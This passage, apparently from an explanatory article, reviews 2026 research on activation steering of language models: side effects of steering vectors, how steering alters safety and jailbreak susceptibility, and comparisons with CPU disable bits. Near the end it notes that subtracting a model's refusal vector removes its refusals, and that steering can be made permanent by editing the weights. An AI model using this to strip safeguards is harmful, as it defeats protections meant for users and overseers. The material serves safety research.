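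Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested preventative steering in nine set-ups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. One used dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, as training data. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly harmful. Preventative steering was among the better of the four existing methods tested. Their own method, which uses a removable set of weights instead of a vector, did better on average, but the uncertainty was too large to tell by how much.

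*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with versions steered during training and versions steered at run time, across two traits and three models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed essentially the same, as did the coherence of the answers. This suggests that the choice between steering during training and steering at run time makes little difference to general ability.

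Steering did change the models' safety. Preventative steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points on all three models, far more than it reduced hallucination. Most developers would welcome that change, but the vector was meant to target hallucination. Steering against sycophancy caused small shifts whose direction depended on the model and the safety test. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed these changes.

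### What else a vector changes

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such effects more systematically. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise or taking the initiative, and built a difference vector for each. They then steered three small open-weight models at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text readable. Each model produced about 128,000 answers, and a separate model graded every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

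Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, but each also changed roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most of these side effects were small, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, although random vectors changed the grades by only about 0.007 points. On the two larger models, the strongest tenth of side effects exceeded 0.75 points. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse.

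A disable bit is more predictable than a steering vector because it acts on a feature the chip's designers defined. The bit for Zenbleed turns off one shortcut, so programs run more slowly but still get the right results. Nobody designed a separate "refusal" part of a language model. Researchers estimate the refusal direction from two groups of examples, so it includes whatever else differed between them. If the refusals were also shorter, the vector will probably make answers shorter.

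Ong and colleagues found that the angle between two vectors explained at most 23% of steering's side effects, which researchers had hoped to predict from it. The angle is the same whichever vector is used to steer, but the side effects often differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

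They predicted the effects better by estimating how the push would change as it passed through the next few layers, then applying a probe for each behaviour to the result. For the strongest predicted effects, this method was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The grades should be read with some caution, because human raters reproduced the grading model's ordering on only four of the 15 main behaviours checked.

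Researchers especially disagree about how to predict damage to safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models and found that harmful requests succeeded more often when a vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction. Removing the overlapping part reduced the harm. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship with refusal in their tests, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that removing the overlap does not fully restore safety. The overlap is probably worth removing where it exists, but its absence is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

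Simple tests can also miss damage from steering. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The steered models largely kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests, but became consistently easier to trick with adversarial prompts.

Changing a steering vector's strength can have unexpected effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Control bits normally combine without trouble, as when Xen sets the LFENCE and Zenbleed bits in one register. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so ordinary vectors may be more predictable.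 Operators still have good reason to test every strength and combination they plan to use.

### Use in products

Little is publicly known about steering in everyday products. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, described putting activation capping into production as an open challenge. The public examples are modest. Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model whose design lets developers add or suppress concepts while it runs. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* calls a system by the company Ramp "production-ready", but Ramp built it for experimentation.

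Companies seem more willing to read a model's internal values than to change them. Google and Anthropic already use probes. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need to monitor models' internal activations, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Caution about steering would be understandable, because a conversation that a probe flags by mistake can go to a second check, while a bad steering vector damages the answer itself.

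People who download a model can steer it themselves, including to remove its safeguards. Lee and colleagues showed that subtracting the refusal vector stops a model from refusing chosen kinds of request.

The owner of the weights can even make some steering permanent. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model by writing a program that edited its weights. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current internal values. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, an edit of this kind has the form

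(*W* + *v*·*s*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*s*·*x*)*v*.

The left side changes the weights. The right side adds the vector *v*, scaled by *s*·*x*, to the original output. A model's owner can therefore make the steering permanent by saving the changed weights to a file, whereas Intel could make the P6's microcode patches permanent only in a new stepping of the chip.
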